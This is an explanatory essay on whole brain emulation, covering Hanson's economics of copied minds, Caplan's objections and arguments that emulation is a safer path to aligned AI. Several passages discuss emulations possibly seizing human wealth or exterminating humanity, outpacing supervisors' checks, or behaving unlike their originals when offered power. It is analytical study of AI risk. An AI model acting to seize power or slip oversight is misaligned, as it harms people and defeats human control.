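# Whole brain emulation: the efficiency, rationality and values of emulated minds

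## What a brain emulation is and what might be removed from one

Whole brain emulation, informally called uploading, is the proposed copying of a particular brain into a computer program, closely enough that the program would behave as the brain's owner does. The economist Robin Hanson calls such a program an "em". No one has emulated a human brain, and the existing models of worm and fly brains reproduce only some of the animals' behaviour. A working human emulation would be software, so people could copy it, run it faster or slower, and edit it. They might remove whatever a task does not need, hoping to get a cheaper and more level-headed worker. It is much less clear whether the remaining program would still have values people could accept.

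Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote the standard technical account of the idea, *Whole Brain Emulation*. Their roadmap grew out of a May 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing discussed what would make emulation feasible. They left ethics, personal identity and economics for later. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field again in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and kept the roadmap's central definition.

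### Emulation, simulation and imitation

A simulation and an emulation both give the same outputs as the original system for the same inputs. A simulation can do this by any method, but an emulation does it by going through the same internal steps as the original, at some chosen level of detail.

Sandberg and Bostrom also put this in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t. The state changes by a rule f, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input from the senses. A second rule g determines behaviour from the state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A program with its own state X and rules F and G simulates the brain if its outputs stay within some tolerance of the brain's when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

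Taken strictly, the definition is probably too demanding for any brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, which means that a tiny difference at the start soon produces different behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, which requires only that the program's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. An emulation that passes does something the original person might have done, though it may not match what she actually does.

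A learned imitation is a model trained on a person's behaviour, or on recordings of her brain, to act as she would without copying the brain's mechanism. Some writers call it a low-fidelity upload. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. Nobody can run this comparison yet. The argument for it is that a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain, so many different minds could have produced the same pages.

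A model can also have as many neurons as a human brain without being an emulation. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, describes a model with 86 billion neurons that researchers at Fudan University ran on some 14,000 graphics processors. They extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, so its connections did not match those of any actual person's brain.

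A partial emulation, such as a faithful model of one retina, captures some of the brain's parts or working principles but does not amount to a whole person. Purpose-built AI, also called "de novo AI", does not copy a brain at all. It includes today's language models, which Schons compares to aeroplanes, since they fly without feathers or flapping. These categories differ partly by degree. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on seven dimensions, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the capacity to change with experience. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the original's neurons. They also set a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation, and note that a model can meet it and still be a poor copy.

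### What there is to copy

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and, when their combined effect is strong enough, sends a brief electrical pulse down its fibre. It passes the signal on through synapses, junctions where one cell makes the next more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and much of what a person has learned appears to lie in those differences.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. To run an emulation from this map, modellers also need equations for how each cell responds to its inputs. For the emulation to learn, they need update rules, which describe how neurons and synapses change with experience over minutes to years. (Sandberg and Bostrom use "update rules" more broadly, for any rule that determines the brain's next state from its current one.) An emulation without update rules could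 hold a conversation but would keep no lasting memory of it.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, by the usual estimate. About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. The 86 billion estimate replaced an older round number of 100 billion. Lent (2025) defends it against critics of its sample size and method in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*.

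Synapse counts are much rougher. Zanichelli and colleagues cite 164 trillion, give or take 17%, for the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. For the whole brain they cite a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion, though the neocortex figure alone exceeds the low end. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015) gives 180 to 320 trillion, or about 2,000 to 4,000 synapses per neuron.

The computing speed needed to run all this is usually measured in FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second. One of the simplest models of a firing neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond, which is 4,000 to 40,000 FLOP/s for one cell in real time. More detailed models take hundreds or thousands of operations per simulated millisecond.

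### From brain to program

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into scanning, translation and simulation.

The scanning method that Sandberg and Bostrom consider technologically simplest destroys the brain. Technicians would take a brain soon after death, or one from cold storage, fix the tissue chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice under an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less, and the workshop's consensus was that tracing them would require a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The scan would record the brain's structure but not its activity, so the person's thoughts at the time would be lost. Sandberg and Bostrom expect some amnesia for the time around the scan but no loss of identity, because people whose brain activity stopped during near-drowning in cold water have recovered with their identities intact.

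Translation turns the images into a model. Software aligns the slices, traces each neuron through them, finds the synapses, sorts the cells into types and estimates the model's parameters, such as the strength of each connection. Researchers did not know in 2008 how many of these parameters could be estimated from images, and they still don't. Zanichelli and colleagues put recording activity in living brains first in their list of capabilities, ahead of mapping structure and running the model, because a wiring diagram alone leaves too many parameters undetermined.

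For humans, they think complete neuron-by-neuron recordings will stay out of reach. The missing numbers would have to come from general methods for predicting a cell's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, which researchers would first develop in small animals. Because the data will come from many individuals, Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, without any particular person's memories and character. Copying a particular person is a further and harder step, and it raises most of the questions about an emulation's values.

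In the simulation stage, Sandberg and Bostrom run the brain model with a simulated body in a simulated world, because people deprived of sensation or movement show intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. The brain model sends out signals for movement, the body model converts them into muscle contractions, the simulated world changes accordingly, and the body model returns the resulting sights, sounds and touches as nerve signals. A robot body could replace the simulated body.

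None of these steps requires anyone to understand why a given circuit is shaped as it is. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that engineers could build a working emulation from a complete inventory of parts and the rules for how they interact, without knowing how the parts produce intelligence. This would be a problem for anyone who wanted to remove something, because an engineer has to know what a part does to leave it out safely, and emulation is attractive largely because it may not require that knowledge.

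### Three kinds of removal

The term "irrelevant features" is used for physical detail, brain functions and mental traits alike. Any of these might be removed from an emulation, but the risks are quite different. Suppose a firm has an emulation of an experienced accountant and wants it to prepare tax returns as cheaply as possible.

The firm's engineers start by removing physical detail. Someone who emulates an old computer reproduces its memory and instructions but ignores the currents in its circuits, because the currents affect the result only through the ones and zeros they represent. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation: small-scale events influence the larger scale only in ways that a simpler description can capture. Lasers have scale separation, but turbulent water doesn't, so no one can predict its large eddies in detail without tracking the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom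 write that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no scale separation at all. In an informal poll, most workshop participants placed the necessary level of detail somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside parts of a cell, well above the level of single molecules. If they are right, the engineers can replace the accountant's individual molecules with averages without changing how she fills in tax returns or whom she loves.

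Engineers might also remove brain functions that an emulation doesn't need. An accountant who lives in a data centre, for example, has little use for the circuits that move her legs. The nearest case that Sandberg and Bostrom discuss is the spinal cord, which stores some learned control of standing and stepping. An emulation without its own cord might spend months of subjective time relearning how to use a body, but they see no great threat to identity, because people with spinal injuries remain who they were. This is weaker evidence about circuits inside the skull, which may serve several purposes at once, so it may be hard to tell which ones a job doesn't require. If the engineers also cut the accountant's ability to read faces, she may stop noticing that a client is lying or frightened.

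Removing mental traits would alter something the accountant cares about, or the mechanisms by which she cares, whereas any damage to her values from leaving out molecules or leg circuits would be a side effect. She gets bored by the fortieth return, and some days she works slowly because she is grieving for her mother. Both cost the firm money, but boredom is part of how she decides what deserves her time, and grief is what her attachment to her mother became when her mother died. It is hard to see how an engineer could delete the grief and leave the attachment as it was.

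Removing boredom also makes the engineers' work harder to check. When they drop molecular detail, they can compare the emulation with the original and count every systematic difference as a fault. When they remove boredom, they want a difference, so they can no longer use the comparison to tell intended changes from damage. The program is also no longer an emulation in the strict sense, because the original person would not behave that way. In their list of success criteria, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that can perform all the tasks of a human job from one that counts as a continuation of the original person. The firm may care only about the first, since it is paying for the job to be done.

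### Efficient, rational and human-compatible

An agent is efficient if it does a lot of useful work per unit of computing, energy or money. It is rational if its choices fit its evidence and a consistent set of preferences. Its values are human-compatible if people can live safely alongside it. It need not share any one person's values.

The standard illustration of inconsistent preferences is a man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. He will pay a penny for each swap to a drink he prefers, and after three swaps he will have his original drink and three fewer pennies. An emulated accountant could have preferences like these about her own affairs and still complete a thousand tax returns an hour, so an emulation can be efficient without being rational. An emulation that tracked every molecule might make perfectly rational choices but need an entire data centre to do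 an afternoon's work.

Rationality does not supply good aims either. An embezzler who correctly judges what the auditors will check, and plans around it, may be consistent, and running him faster would let him do more harm. Many honest and kind people are slow and muddled about probabilities, but safe to live with. An edit that improves an emulation's efficiency, rationality or values is therefore no evidence about the other two.

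### The underlying assumption and the four positions

Whole brain emulation assumes that a program can have the functions of a mind, such as remembering, planning, learning and pursuing goals. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption computability, meaning that a computer can in principle compute whatever the brain does, or at least whatever affects behaviour. They add that this would not show that any practical machine could do it. They set aside whether an emulation would be conscious. In their view, the claim that an emulation could do a human job needs no strong metaphysical assumption, but the claim that it could be conscious requires at least that different physical materials can support the same mental state.

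People who accept the assumption still disagree about what would follow. The most optimistic economic view is that emulations would be productive workers with recognisably human minds. Some writers on AI risk see emulation as a safer route to advanced AI, because an emulation would start with a person's values, whereas a purpose-built system would have to acquire them. Others expect competition among emulations to remove their human traits, because versions with fewer attachments that interfere with their work would get the jobs. A fourth view is that purpose-built AI would arrive before emulations and do the same jobs better.

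## The case that emulations would be productive workers with human minds

The idea that ems would be productive workers with recognisably human minds comes largely from Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University and once worked as an AI researcher. He first set it out in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and developed it in the book *The Age of Em* (2016). In both he assumes that people learn to make ems before anyone can write software with human-level intelligence, and he uses ordinary economics to work out the consequences. The book mostly assumes competitive markets with little regulation. Hanson presents the result as a forecast and doesn't recommend it.

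### Why the minds would stay human

Hanson's argument assumes that engineers could build an em from its parts and still not understand how the whole is organised. He made this assumption in 1994, and Sandberg and Bostrom later made it too. In a talk about the book, Hanson put it more starkly, describing an em as a black box that people can switch on or off, copy, erase and run at different speeds. They can't combine one person's music with another's memory of a Christmas holiday. The book is a little less strict, and allows a limited set of "tweaks" that improve an em without reorganising it.

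In this world, an employer who wants a better accountant has to find one who is seldom bored, scan her, and make as many copies as he needs, because he can't delete boredom from an accountant's mind. Hanson therefore expects most of the efficiency gain to come from choosing unusual people, with very little removed from anyone's mind. The ems' mental traits would stay near the human range, though a typical em would be far more capable and hard-working than a typical human.

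Hanson also doubts that removing traits that seem unproductive would help. In *Alexander on Age of Em* he answers the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who expects competition to reduce ems to something inhuman. Hanson writes that workers who take breaks get more done, and that the gain doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind may notice a problem that someone absorbed in the immediate task would miss, and love and sex help people form and keep relationships. He thinks it would make more sense to repair and reuse such traits than to discard them, at least early in the em era, but he gives no assurance about later periods.

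The weak point is how long the engineers would remain ignorant. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, reviewed the book, and a reader named Tom West commented that anyone able to emulate brains would also know how to suppress an em's self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part that one could cut out of a brain and leave the rest working. West agreed that this is true now, but answered that people who already had ems would have an endless supply of subjects to experiment on. Hanson himself pointed out in his 1994 essay that experimenters could run an altered em repeatedly from an identical starting point, which supports West's answer.

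The book also describes the typical em as running at a thousand times human speed. An era of only one or two calendar years would give em neuroscientists a thousand years or more of thinking time. In 1994 Hanson accepted that the era he described would end once people could modify minds substantially. His prediction that ems would have human minds covers only the period before that, and the argument does not establish how long that period would last.

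### How copying lowers wages

Hanson's 1994 essay considers an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, spouse and unique possessions, and the copy would have to start from scratch. Hanson argues that she might well agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy would need no childhood or law school, and could earn a lawyer's wage from its first day. She might agree even if the copy started life in debt for its hardware, provided its wages would cover the repayments and leave enough to live on.

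Suppose, using invented numbers, that contract lawyers earn $100 an hour, running an em costs $1 an hour, and this lawyer finds life acceptable at $3 an hour. She and her lenders will keep making copies as long as the copies can find work for more than $3, and each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down. If an equally able lawyer would accept $2, copies of that lawyer will take over the work and soon make up most contract lawyers. Other lawyers can't keep the wage up by refusing to make copies at that rate.

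Wages also depend on competition between different people. A single family of copies could limit its numbers and keep its price high, as the maker of a popular program does. Hanson estimates in the book that once 1,000 scanned people were competing for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks were available, almost all wages would fall to about four times the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities, or less. In the example, that means $4 an hour or less. He calls such wages "Malthusian" and notes that most people lived on something similar before industry.

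Ems on these wages need not be hungry, ill or in pain, because a comfortable virtual world costs very little to run. Total wealth would rise, and biological humans, who own nearly everything at the start, could retire on their investments. Humans who owned little besides their ability to work would starve unless they had arranged insurance or some form of sharing beforehand. The forecast of near-subsistence income is for the typical copy, and an em who made few copies might do well. *Racing Toward The Spike* quotes Hanson as saying that someone who limited their copying could turn initial savings into "fabulous wealth".

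Copying would also allow a small number of people to fill many of the economy's jobs. Every employer who wanted the country's best tax accountant could hire a copy of her, instead of competing for her time as they do today. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", a clan being all the copies of one original human. In his talk he guessed that most ems would descend from a few hundred people, as exceptional as Nobel laureates and Olympic champions. Ems might work 12 hours in each subjective day, and most would have a subjective age of 50 or more, near their peak productivity. He allows in the 1994 essay that large families of copies might do worse in creative work, because they would think too much alike.

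"Spurs", copies made at the start of a working day and ended or retired by its close, would do much of the work. A spur doesn't rest, so it costs only a half or a third as much per hour of work, though it can't carry forward what it learns. Hanson gives the example of a plumber who remembers 20 years of two-hour working days. Every morning he splits into a thousand copies, each of which does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. He remembers a life of leisure, but about 99% of the hours he and his copies live are spent working.

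### Why the economy would grow faster

Hanson's growth forecast follows from treating workers as something a factory can make. In a common economic model, output is Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a), where K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, A is the level of technology, and a is a number between 0 and 1. If a is one third, doubling capital alone raises output by only about 26%, while doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Raising and training a person takes about two decades, so the supply of workers soon falls behind the supply of machines. Ems would remove that limit, and the economy could then grow about as fast as factories could build more factories and more hardware for ems.

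Hanson estimates that speed in two ways. The first uses a 3D printer that had already printed about half of its own parts in three days. If making the other half took between one and ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in one to five weeks. The second uses past growth. By his figures, the economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years among foragers and every 1,000 years among farmers, and has doubled about every 15 years in the industrial era. If the next jump in the growth rate were about as large as the last two, the economy would double in between a week and a month, according to the book. (The rounded figures here give a slower range of three weeks to nearly three months.) Hanson uses one month for the rest of his calculations.

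Ems would probably speed up growth if they could do most human jobs and factories could make their hardware quickly. The monthly figure is much less certain, because it is extrapolated from only two earlier jumps, and because a printer that copies its own parts still needs somebody to mine the metal and generate the electricity.

### What ems would care about

The values of the em population could change without anyone editing an individual em's values. In the 1994 essay, lenders cause much of this change. They want their money back, so they look for capable people who are content to work hard for little, and pay for copies of them. People who dislike making copies become a shrinking share of the population. Those who copy themselves recklessly, because they enjoy being numerous, multiply quickly and then lose out. Hanson expects that after many rounds of copying, ems would give up any luxury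 that didn't raise their long-run productivity.

*Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld, lists the book's predictions about values, with page references. Hanson expects an em copy to identify strongly with its job, because it is usually created to fill that job. He also expects ems to be more conscientious, intelligent and cooperative than people are now, and less neurotic, because employers would choose them for productivity.

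Ems would also take the end of a short-lived copy, or spur, more lightly. Hanson compares a spur to a party guest who has taken a drug that will erase all memory of the party. The guest could panic that he is about to die, or he could calmly accept that he will be around tomorrow and will have forgotten the evening. Hanson predicts that most ems would take the second attitude. He claims only that ems who held it would do better in their world, not that it is philosophically correct.

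Hanson's broadest prediction is that ems would be more like traditional farmers than like people in rich countries today. They would care more about self-control, religion, marriage, honour and hard work, and less about novelty, art, travel and self-expression. He reasons that societies moved away from farming values as they grew rich, so workers near subsistence should return to them. But the poverty of farming societies came with hunger, disease and the threat of early death, which his ems would mostly escape. If those dangers produced the farmers' values, low wages alone may not restore those values. The first ems would also be adults at the height of their careers, with their values already formed.

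Some of the predictions conflict. Most ems would be subjectively old, and older people support war less, but Hanson also expects farmer-like ems to be more comfortable with war. Oesterheld suggests that ems might care more about animals because they would have no reason to farm them, whereas Hanson's farmers are less troubled by the domination of animals, slaves and foreigners. This tolerance of domination bears most directly on whether people could live safely beside ems, because ems might well see biological humans as foreigners.

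Oesterheld tentatively expects more regulation than Hanson does, and several of the predictions depend on there being little. He also thinks such arguments should shift anyone's probabilities by a few percentage points at most, though that caution covers his further step of applying them to civilisations on other planets.

### Caplan's objections and Hanson's answers

In his June 2016 review, "What's Wrong in *The Age of Em*", Caplan accepts the technology but disputes Hanson's reasoning. He asks why employers who could choose anyone on Earth wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, Caplan thinks, most of the analogies with ordinary people that Hanson uses to predict ems' behavior would fail. In a shorter assessment, he calls it "silly" to discuss ems' love lives and religion.

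In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that past workers also differed a great deal in how long they worked and how readily they submitted. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and historians still understand them by analogy with people today. He expects the same to be true of ems who are somewhat more submissive than today's workers.

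*My Questions For Bryan* reports Caplan's view that everything depends on which people are emulated, and that if he is right about docility, at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book are wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan then lowered the figure to 80%. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted again, setting aside four of the 23 passages as misreadings or as involving no real judgement. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the remaining 19, or 63%, and half of those disagreements came from his assumption that ems would be robot-like. The scores therefore mostly reflect that one dispute. Hanson has more evidence on it, since he drew on dozens of studies of productivity and Caplan named no group of highly productive workers who fit his description. But no employer has ever been able to pick one person out of billions and copy her, and Caplan's guess may be right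 for routine work.

Caplan also expects owners to motivate ems with threats of pain. Hanson answers that pain seems to work only for the most routine and physical labour. In his rejoinder, Caplan objects that the research behind this claim covers workers who were free to quit. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and quickly built a bomb. Their case shows that frightened people can do complex work, but not that fear made them better at it, and American physicists who were free to resign had built a bomb first. Caplan's argument about information is better. Punishment is wasteful when an owner can't tell whether a slave is lazy or unable to do more, but an owner with thousands of copies of the same worker would know exactly what that worker can do.

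Caplan's simplest point is that docile slaves are more profitable than defiant ones, because the owner spends nothing on coercion. Hanson's book gives an economic reason to doubt that slavery would spread. If free ems already work for little more than their running costs, an owner gains little by enslaving them. But the saving, though small in dollars, could be a large share of costs. In the lawyer example, an owner who paid only for hardware would save $2 of every $3, a big advantage over a competitor who pays wages.

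In *Caplan Debate Status* Hanson adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned would either volunteer because they expected decent treatment or be killed against their will. That might protect the first ems, but it does much less for later copies. Hanson warned in 1994 that thieves who stole a single copy could torture millions more into working as slaves.

Caplan puts the chance that ems would lead to the economy doubling every month at one in a million at most. He expects zoning, regulation and shortages of natural resources to limit growth, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson replies that someone could have said much the same before farming or industry, and that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. His reply answers the claim that growth can't accelerate sharply, but it doesn't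 establish how fast growth would become, because an economy that doubles every month has to overcome each new obstacle within weeks.

Caplan also doubts that humans could retire safely. Hanson hopes that ems would leave human property alone because both groups would depend on the same laws and financial institutions. Caplan calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, the risk would reach about 40% in one calendar year. That figure assumes about a hundred generations, but the typical speed in Hanson's book would allow only about 40 generations of 25 years each. The risk would then be roughly 18%, which is still alarming. Hanson answered that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. After the two debated in October 2016, Caplan reported that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year, and Hanson commented that he had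 meant at most 30%.

Hanson and Caplan weigh human extinction very differently. Asked to rate possible futures from 0 to 10, Hanson gave 5 to one that reaches the em era and 4.9 to the same future with biological humans extinct a year later. He later explained that a tenth of a point is a huge loss when the total value at stake is huge. Caplan wrote that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, however many ems survived. Caplan's scenario is safer for humans than Hanson's, because he expects owners to select ems so heavily for docility that they would pose no serious threat.

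Hanson's recent public work has mostly been about subjects other than ems. In 2025 he discussed AI, prediction markets and machine consciousness in Closer To Truth's *Robin Hanson on the Age of AI and Large Language Models*. The posts in his blog's archive from late September and October 2026 are mainly about cultural drift and morality. One is called "Don't Other AIs", and none has ems in its title. He may still hold the views he published in 2016, but he doesn't appear to have promoted them lately.

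### Which predictions need an unregulated market

Some of Hanson's conclusions require only that a working em can be copied. Training one em could supply any number of skilled workers, a backup could replace a lost worker, and the best person for a job could do it in many places at once. These conclusions would hold under almost any laws that didn't ban copying altogether.

For wages to fall to near subsistence, somebody must also be free to keep making copies until they reach that level, and rival clans must fail to agree on a limit. A cap on copies or an enforced minimum wage would stop wages falling that far. Hanson accepts in the book that strong global coordination could prevent the fall, but thinks it would take intrusive surveillance, since a country that allowed copying could undercut the rest. In 1994 he preferred to allow copying and tax it to help those who lost their wages. That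 would leave wages low but could change who ended up poor. The dominance of a few hundred or a thousand people also depends on free copying, because a limit on copies per person would force employers to hire more widely.

The predictions about values rest on even more assumptions. The farmer-like outlook depends on low wages, and therefore on everything that low wages depend on. Whether ems would be indifferent to the end of a spur depends partly on the law. If every spur had a right to go on living, firms might still use spurs, because they could run retired ones slowly and running costs fall in proportion to speed. A thousand retired spurs running at a thousandth of human speed would cost about as much as one em at full human speed. But ems would then have less reason to become comfortable with being ended, since few of them would face it.

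The prediction that ems would keep human minds depends on engineers being unable to redesign a brain, not on a free market. Competition gives firms a strong reason to learn how to redesign one. One reader of Hanson's reply to Alexander pointed out that an em that did the same work with 10% less processing power could take over an industry, and that its designers could live on the licence fees. Regulation would undermine Hanson's forecast about wages, but it might make his forecast about minds more likely to hold, because a ban on editing could keep ems human after engineers had learned how to change them.

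## The case that emulation is a safer route to advanced AI

Hanson treats ems mainly as workers and expects their values to be by-products of the labour market. Some writers on AI risk want ems because ems would start with human values.

### Values nobody has to write down

These writers hope to avoid the problem of value specification, which is how to get a very capable AI system to work towards the right goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists it among the problems that several research agendas share. A developer who writes down a goal may leave out something important, and a capable system may then achieve the goal in a way that nobody wanted. Greater intelligence wouldn't correct the mistake if the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A goal can also be dangerous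 without being hostile. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) imagines a system that values scientific progress but is neutral about whether humans exist. He would not expect humans to survive alongside it in the long run.

The argument for emulation runs as follows:

1. Some people have values that others can safely live with.
2. A faithful emulation of such a person has the same values, because it reproduces whatever in her brain produces them.
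3. Developers could copy the emulation, run it faster and perhaps improve it, until it could do the work of advanced AI.
4. So developers could have highly capable AI with human-compatible values without ever writing those values down.

If an emulation behaves as the original person would, then almost by definition it also acts on that person's values, at least when it first starts running. It is less certain that those values are safe in a copy. Most people have never had the power to do great harm, so an accountant's blameless career is limited evidence of what a thousand fast copies of the accountant would do. An improved emulation is also no longer a faithful copy, so each improvement weakens the original reason for trusting it. No one has yet shown that human values survive copying errors and deliberate edits.

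The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on a theory of human values. A good enough scan would capture a person's kindness even if no one knew which circuits produce it. But without knowing the circuits, no one could be sure that a pared-down emulation would keep that kindness.

### Bostrom's and Chalmers's reasons

Bostrom, who wrote the 2008 roadmap with Sandberg, gave three reasons in *Superintelligence* (2014) to think emulation is safer than other routes to advanced AI. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, summarise these reasons and find a flaw in each.

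People have long experience of predicting other people, so they and emulations should be able to reason about each other's behavior. Mineault and colleagues reply that this may fail for a mind that runs much faster than a human one. At the typical speed in Hanson's book, an emulation would experience nearly three years between a supervisor's daily checks. Bostrom also expects emulations to inherit human motives, but these include aggression and the pursuit of power.

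His remaining reason is that people could see emulation coming and prepare, because it needs heavy investment in scanning and recording equipment, whereas a scientific insight might suddenly speed up other kinds of AI. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, similarly argues in its profile *Whole brain emulation* that researchers would very likely emulate a simple worm before a human, which would give some warning. Mineault and colleagues object that early, coarse emulations might help to build better ones, so the last stages could go faster than anyone expected.

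Chalmers uses the term "human-based AI" for both emulations and enhanced humans. He thinks they would probably keep the basic values of their human sources but differ in less basic ones. An emulation that wants to survive, as its original did, might come to care more about other emulations than about biological people. Such differences would grow if designers made many copies of one person or adjusted the copies' values. Human-based AI would also inherit desires that people would rather not have, but Chalmers sees an advantage in how well people understand these flaws. That advantage would shrink if great speed or power produced flaws that no human has shown.

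His list of maxims for dealing with superhuman AI begins "Human-based AI first (if possible)". His reasons are mostly self-interested, including the chance that people themselves could survive as emulations. He is undecided on moral grounds, because someone could argue for creating an objectively better species instead. He also warns that AI systems with good values may fail to pass them on. In a crisis, they might have to build a powerful successor too quickly to get its values right.

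### Running trusted people faster

The most direct way to act on the argument is to scan already trusted people and have their emulations work on AI safety. In 2023 David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, presented a plan that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discussed it with Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and their host in the online dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023).

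The host saw uploading as an alternative to slowing AI down or making safety researchers more productive, because it would run the researchers faster. OpenAI was planning at the time to build an automated safety researcher for the same purpose, but people might have better reason to trust an emulated human's motives than a language model's.

Under the plan, technicians would expand thin pieces of brain tissue to eleven times their size in each direction and photograph them with light-sheet microscopes. They would record the wiring and the density of many proteins in the cell membranes, because these help determine how a neuron responds to its inputs. One participant thought it about 70% likely that the membrane proteins would delay the project, because nobody yet knew how to label enough kinds at once.

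The participants estimated the cost from the volume of tissue. The brain and spinal cord take up about 1,400 cubic centimetres, which would swell to about 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope images about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost about $120 billion, before research and running costs. If the shapes of cells and synapses predict the protein densities, the project could use much faster X-ray imaging, with equipment costing about $3 billion. Researchers would first have to test whether they do by measuring the proteins in samples from every brain area.

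Researchers could test the method on organoids, which are small lab-grown clumps of human brain cells. They would record an organoid's activity, scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recordings. Such tests could reveal errors in how the cells are modelled, but an organoid has no behaviour or values to compare with the model's.

Even a successful scan might not produce a useful researcher. The list of questions the participants left open includes a warning from Dalrymple, relayed by the host, that the upload might resemble H.M., a patient who couldn't form new memories. That could happen if the modellers hadn't worked out the brain's update rules. Such an emulation might keep the original person's good intentions but be little help with a long research project.

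### Imitating a brain without copying it

Because brains are difficult to scan, some researchers have considered training networks to imitate people instead. Language models have already gained broad abilities by imitating human behaviour and then training further. Mineault and colleagues ask whether imitating brain activity as well as behaviour could produce a system with a person's abilities and safe habits, which they call an embodied digital twin.

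To build one, researchers would train a network on recordings of a person or animal to predict their next brain activity and behaviour from what came before. They would connect it to a simulated body in a simulated world, then train it on situations that the recordings didn't cover. Work on animals has begun. In one project, researchers trained a network to move a simulated rat's body as real rats move, and found that the network's internal activity resembled activity in the rats' own movement circuits. This result supports the method for movement, but it is very little evidence about whether the method would reproduce motives.

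Mineault and colleagues compare judging a twin to judging a weather model. A good twin can't match its original's exact activity for long, but it should get the "climate" right by behaving as its original typically does. For safety, though, rare behaviour may matter more than typical behaviour. A twin could behave almost exactly like a person on ordinary days and still act differently from her the first time someone offered it control of an army.

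Mineault and colleagues argue that only a small proportion of the systems that could behave intelligently would be safe to live with. Training a twin on brain activity and giving it a body might rule out many of the unsafe ones, though they say that this premise still needs careful examination. The further training could also undo some of the benefit. If designers reward the twin for completing tasks in its simulated world, they have to choose what to reward, which is the problem of value specification again.

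A lack of data is a more immediate obstacle. Public archives hold around 100,000 hours of neural recordings, but the recordings of single neurons come mostly from zebrafish and mice. Researchers also usually have only one kind of recording from each subject, such as a wiring diagram from one mouse and electrical readings from another. To use such patchy data, the writer Gwern suggests in *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* modelling the brain region by region, using a type of neural network called an AUNN. Each regional model would learn from the detailed data available for its region, and together the models would have to reproduce measurements of the whole brain, such as its electrical rhythms or even the person's IQ and personality scores. As scans improved, engineers could replace the regional models one by one with realistic simulations.

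Gwern also hopes to copy individuals without scanning their whole brains. Researchers would train a general model on as many people as possible, then adapt it to one person by scanning the regions that best distinguished her from others until the money ran out. This could work if people's brains differ as little as Gwern suspects. But the general model would fill in whatever the scans missed. If they missed what made someone unusually honest, her upload might have only ordinary honesty.

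In the dialogue about Dalrymple's plan, Thiergart worried that a large network trained to predict brain activity might become powerful without its goals being aligned with human intentions. Training could find a process that produced the right outputs in familiar situations but behaved unpredictably in new ones. Another participant agreed, and said that a scan gives better assurance because it records the physical structure that causes a person's behaviour. Modellers can deduce from that structure what she would do in a new situation, whereas a trained network has to generalise from what she did before.

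This is a good reason to prefer a scan, but it applies fully only if the modellers know the equations for calculating activity from structure. Dalrymple's plan would use machine learning to find those equations, so a scanned emulation would also depend partly on generalisation. It would still have an advantage, because experimenters could compare both its responses and their causes with those in biological tissue.

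### Uploading a person gradually

A 2025 proposal goes further and treats aligning an AI with a person as a slow way of uploading her. It argues that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, and that an agent smarter than the person could hardly share her goals unless its builders had, knowingly or not, built it around an emulation of her. To act for her in unfamiliar situations, an AI would need an increasingly detailed model of her, which would eventually amount to an emulation.

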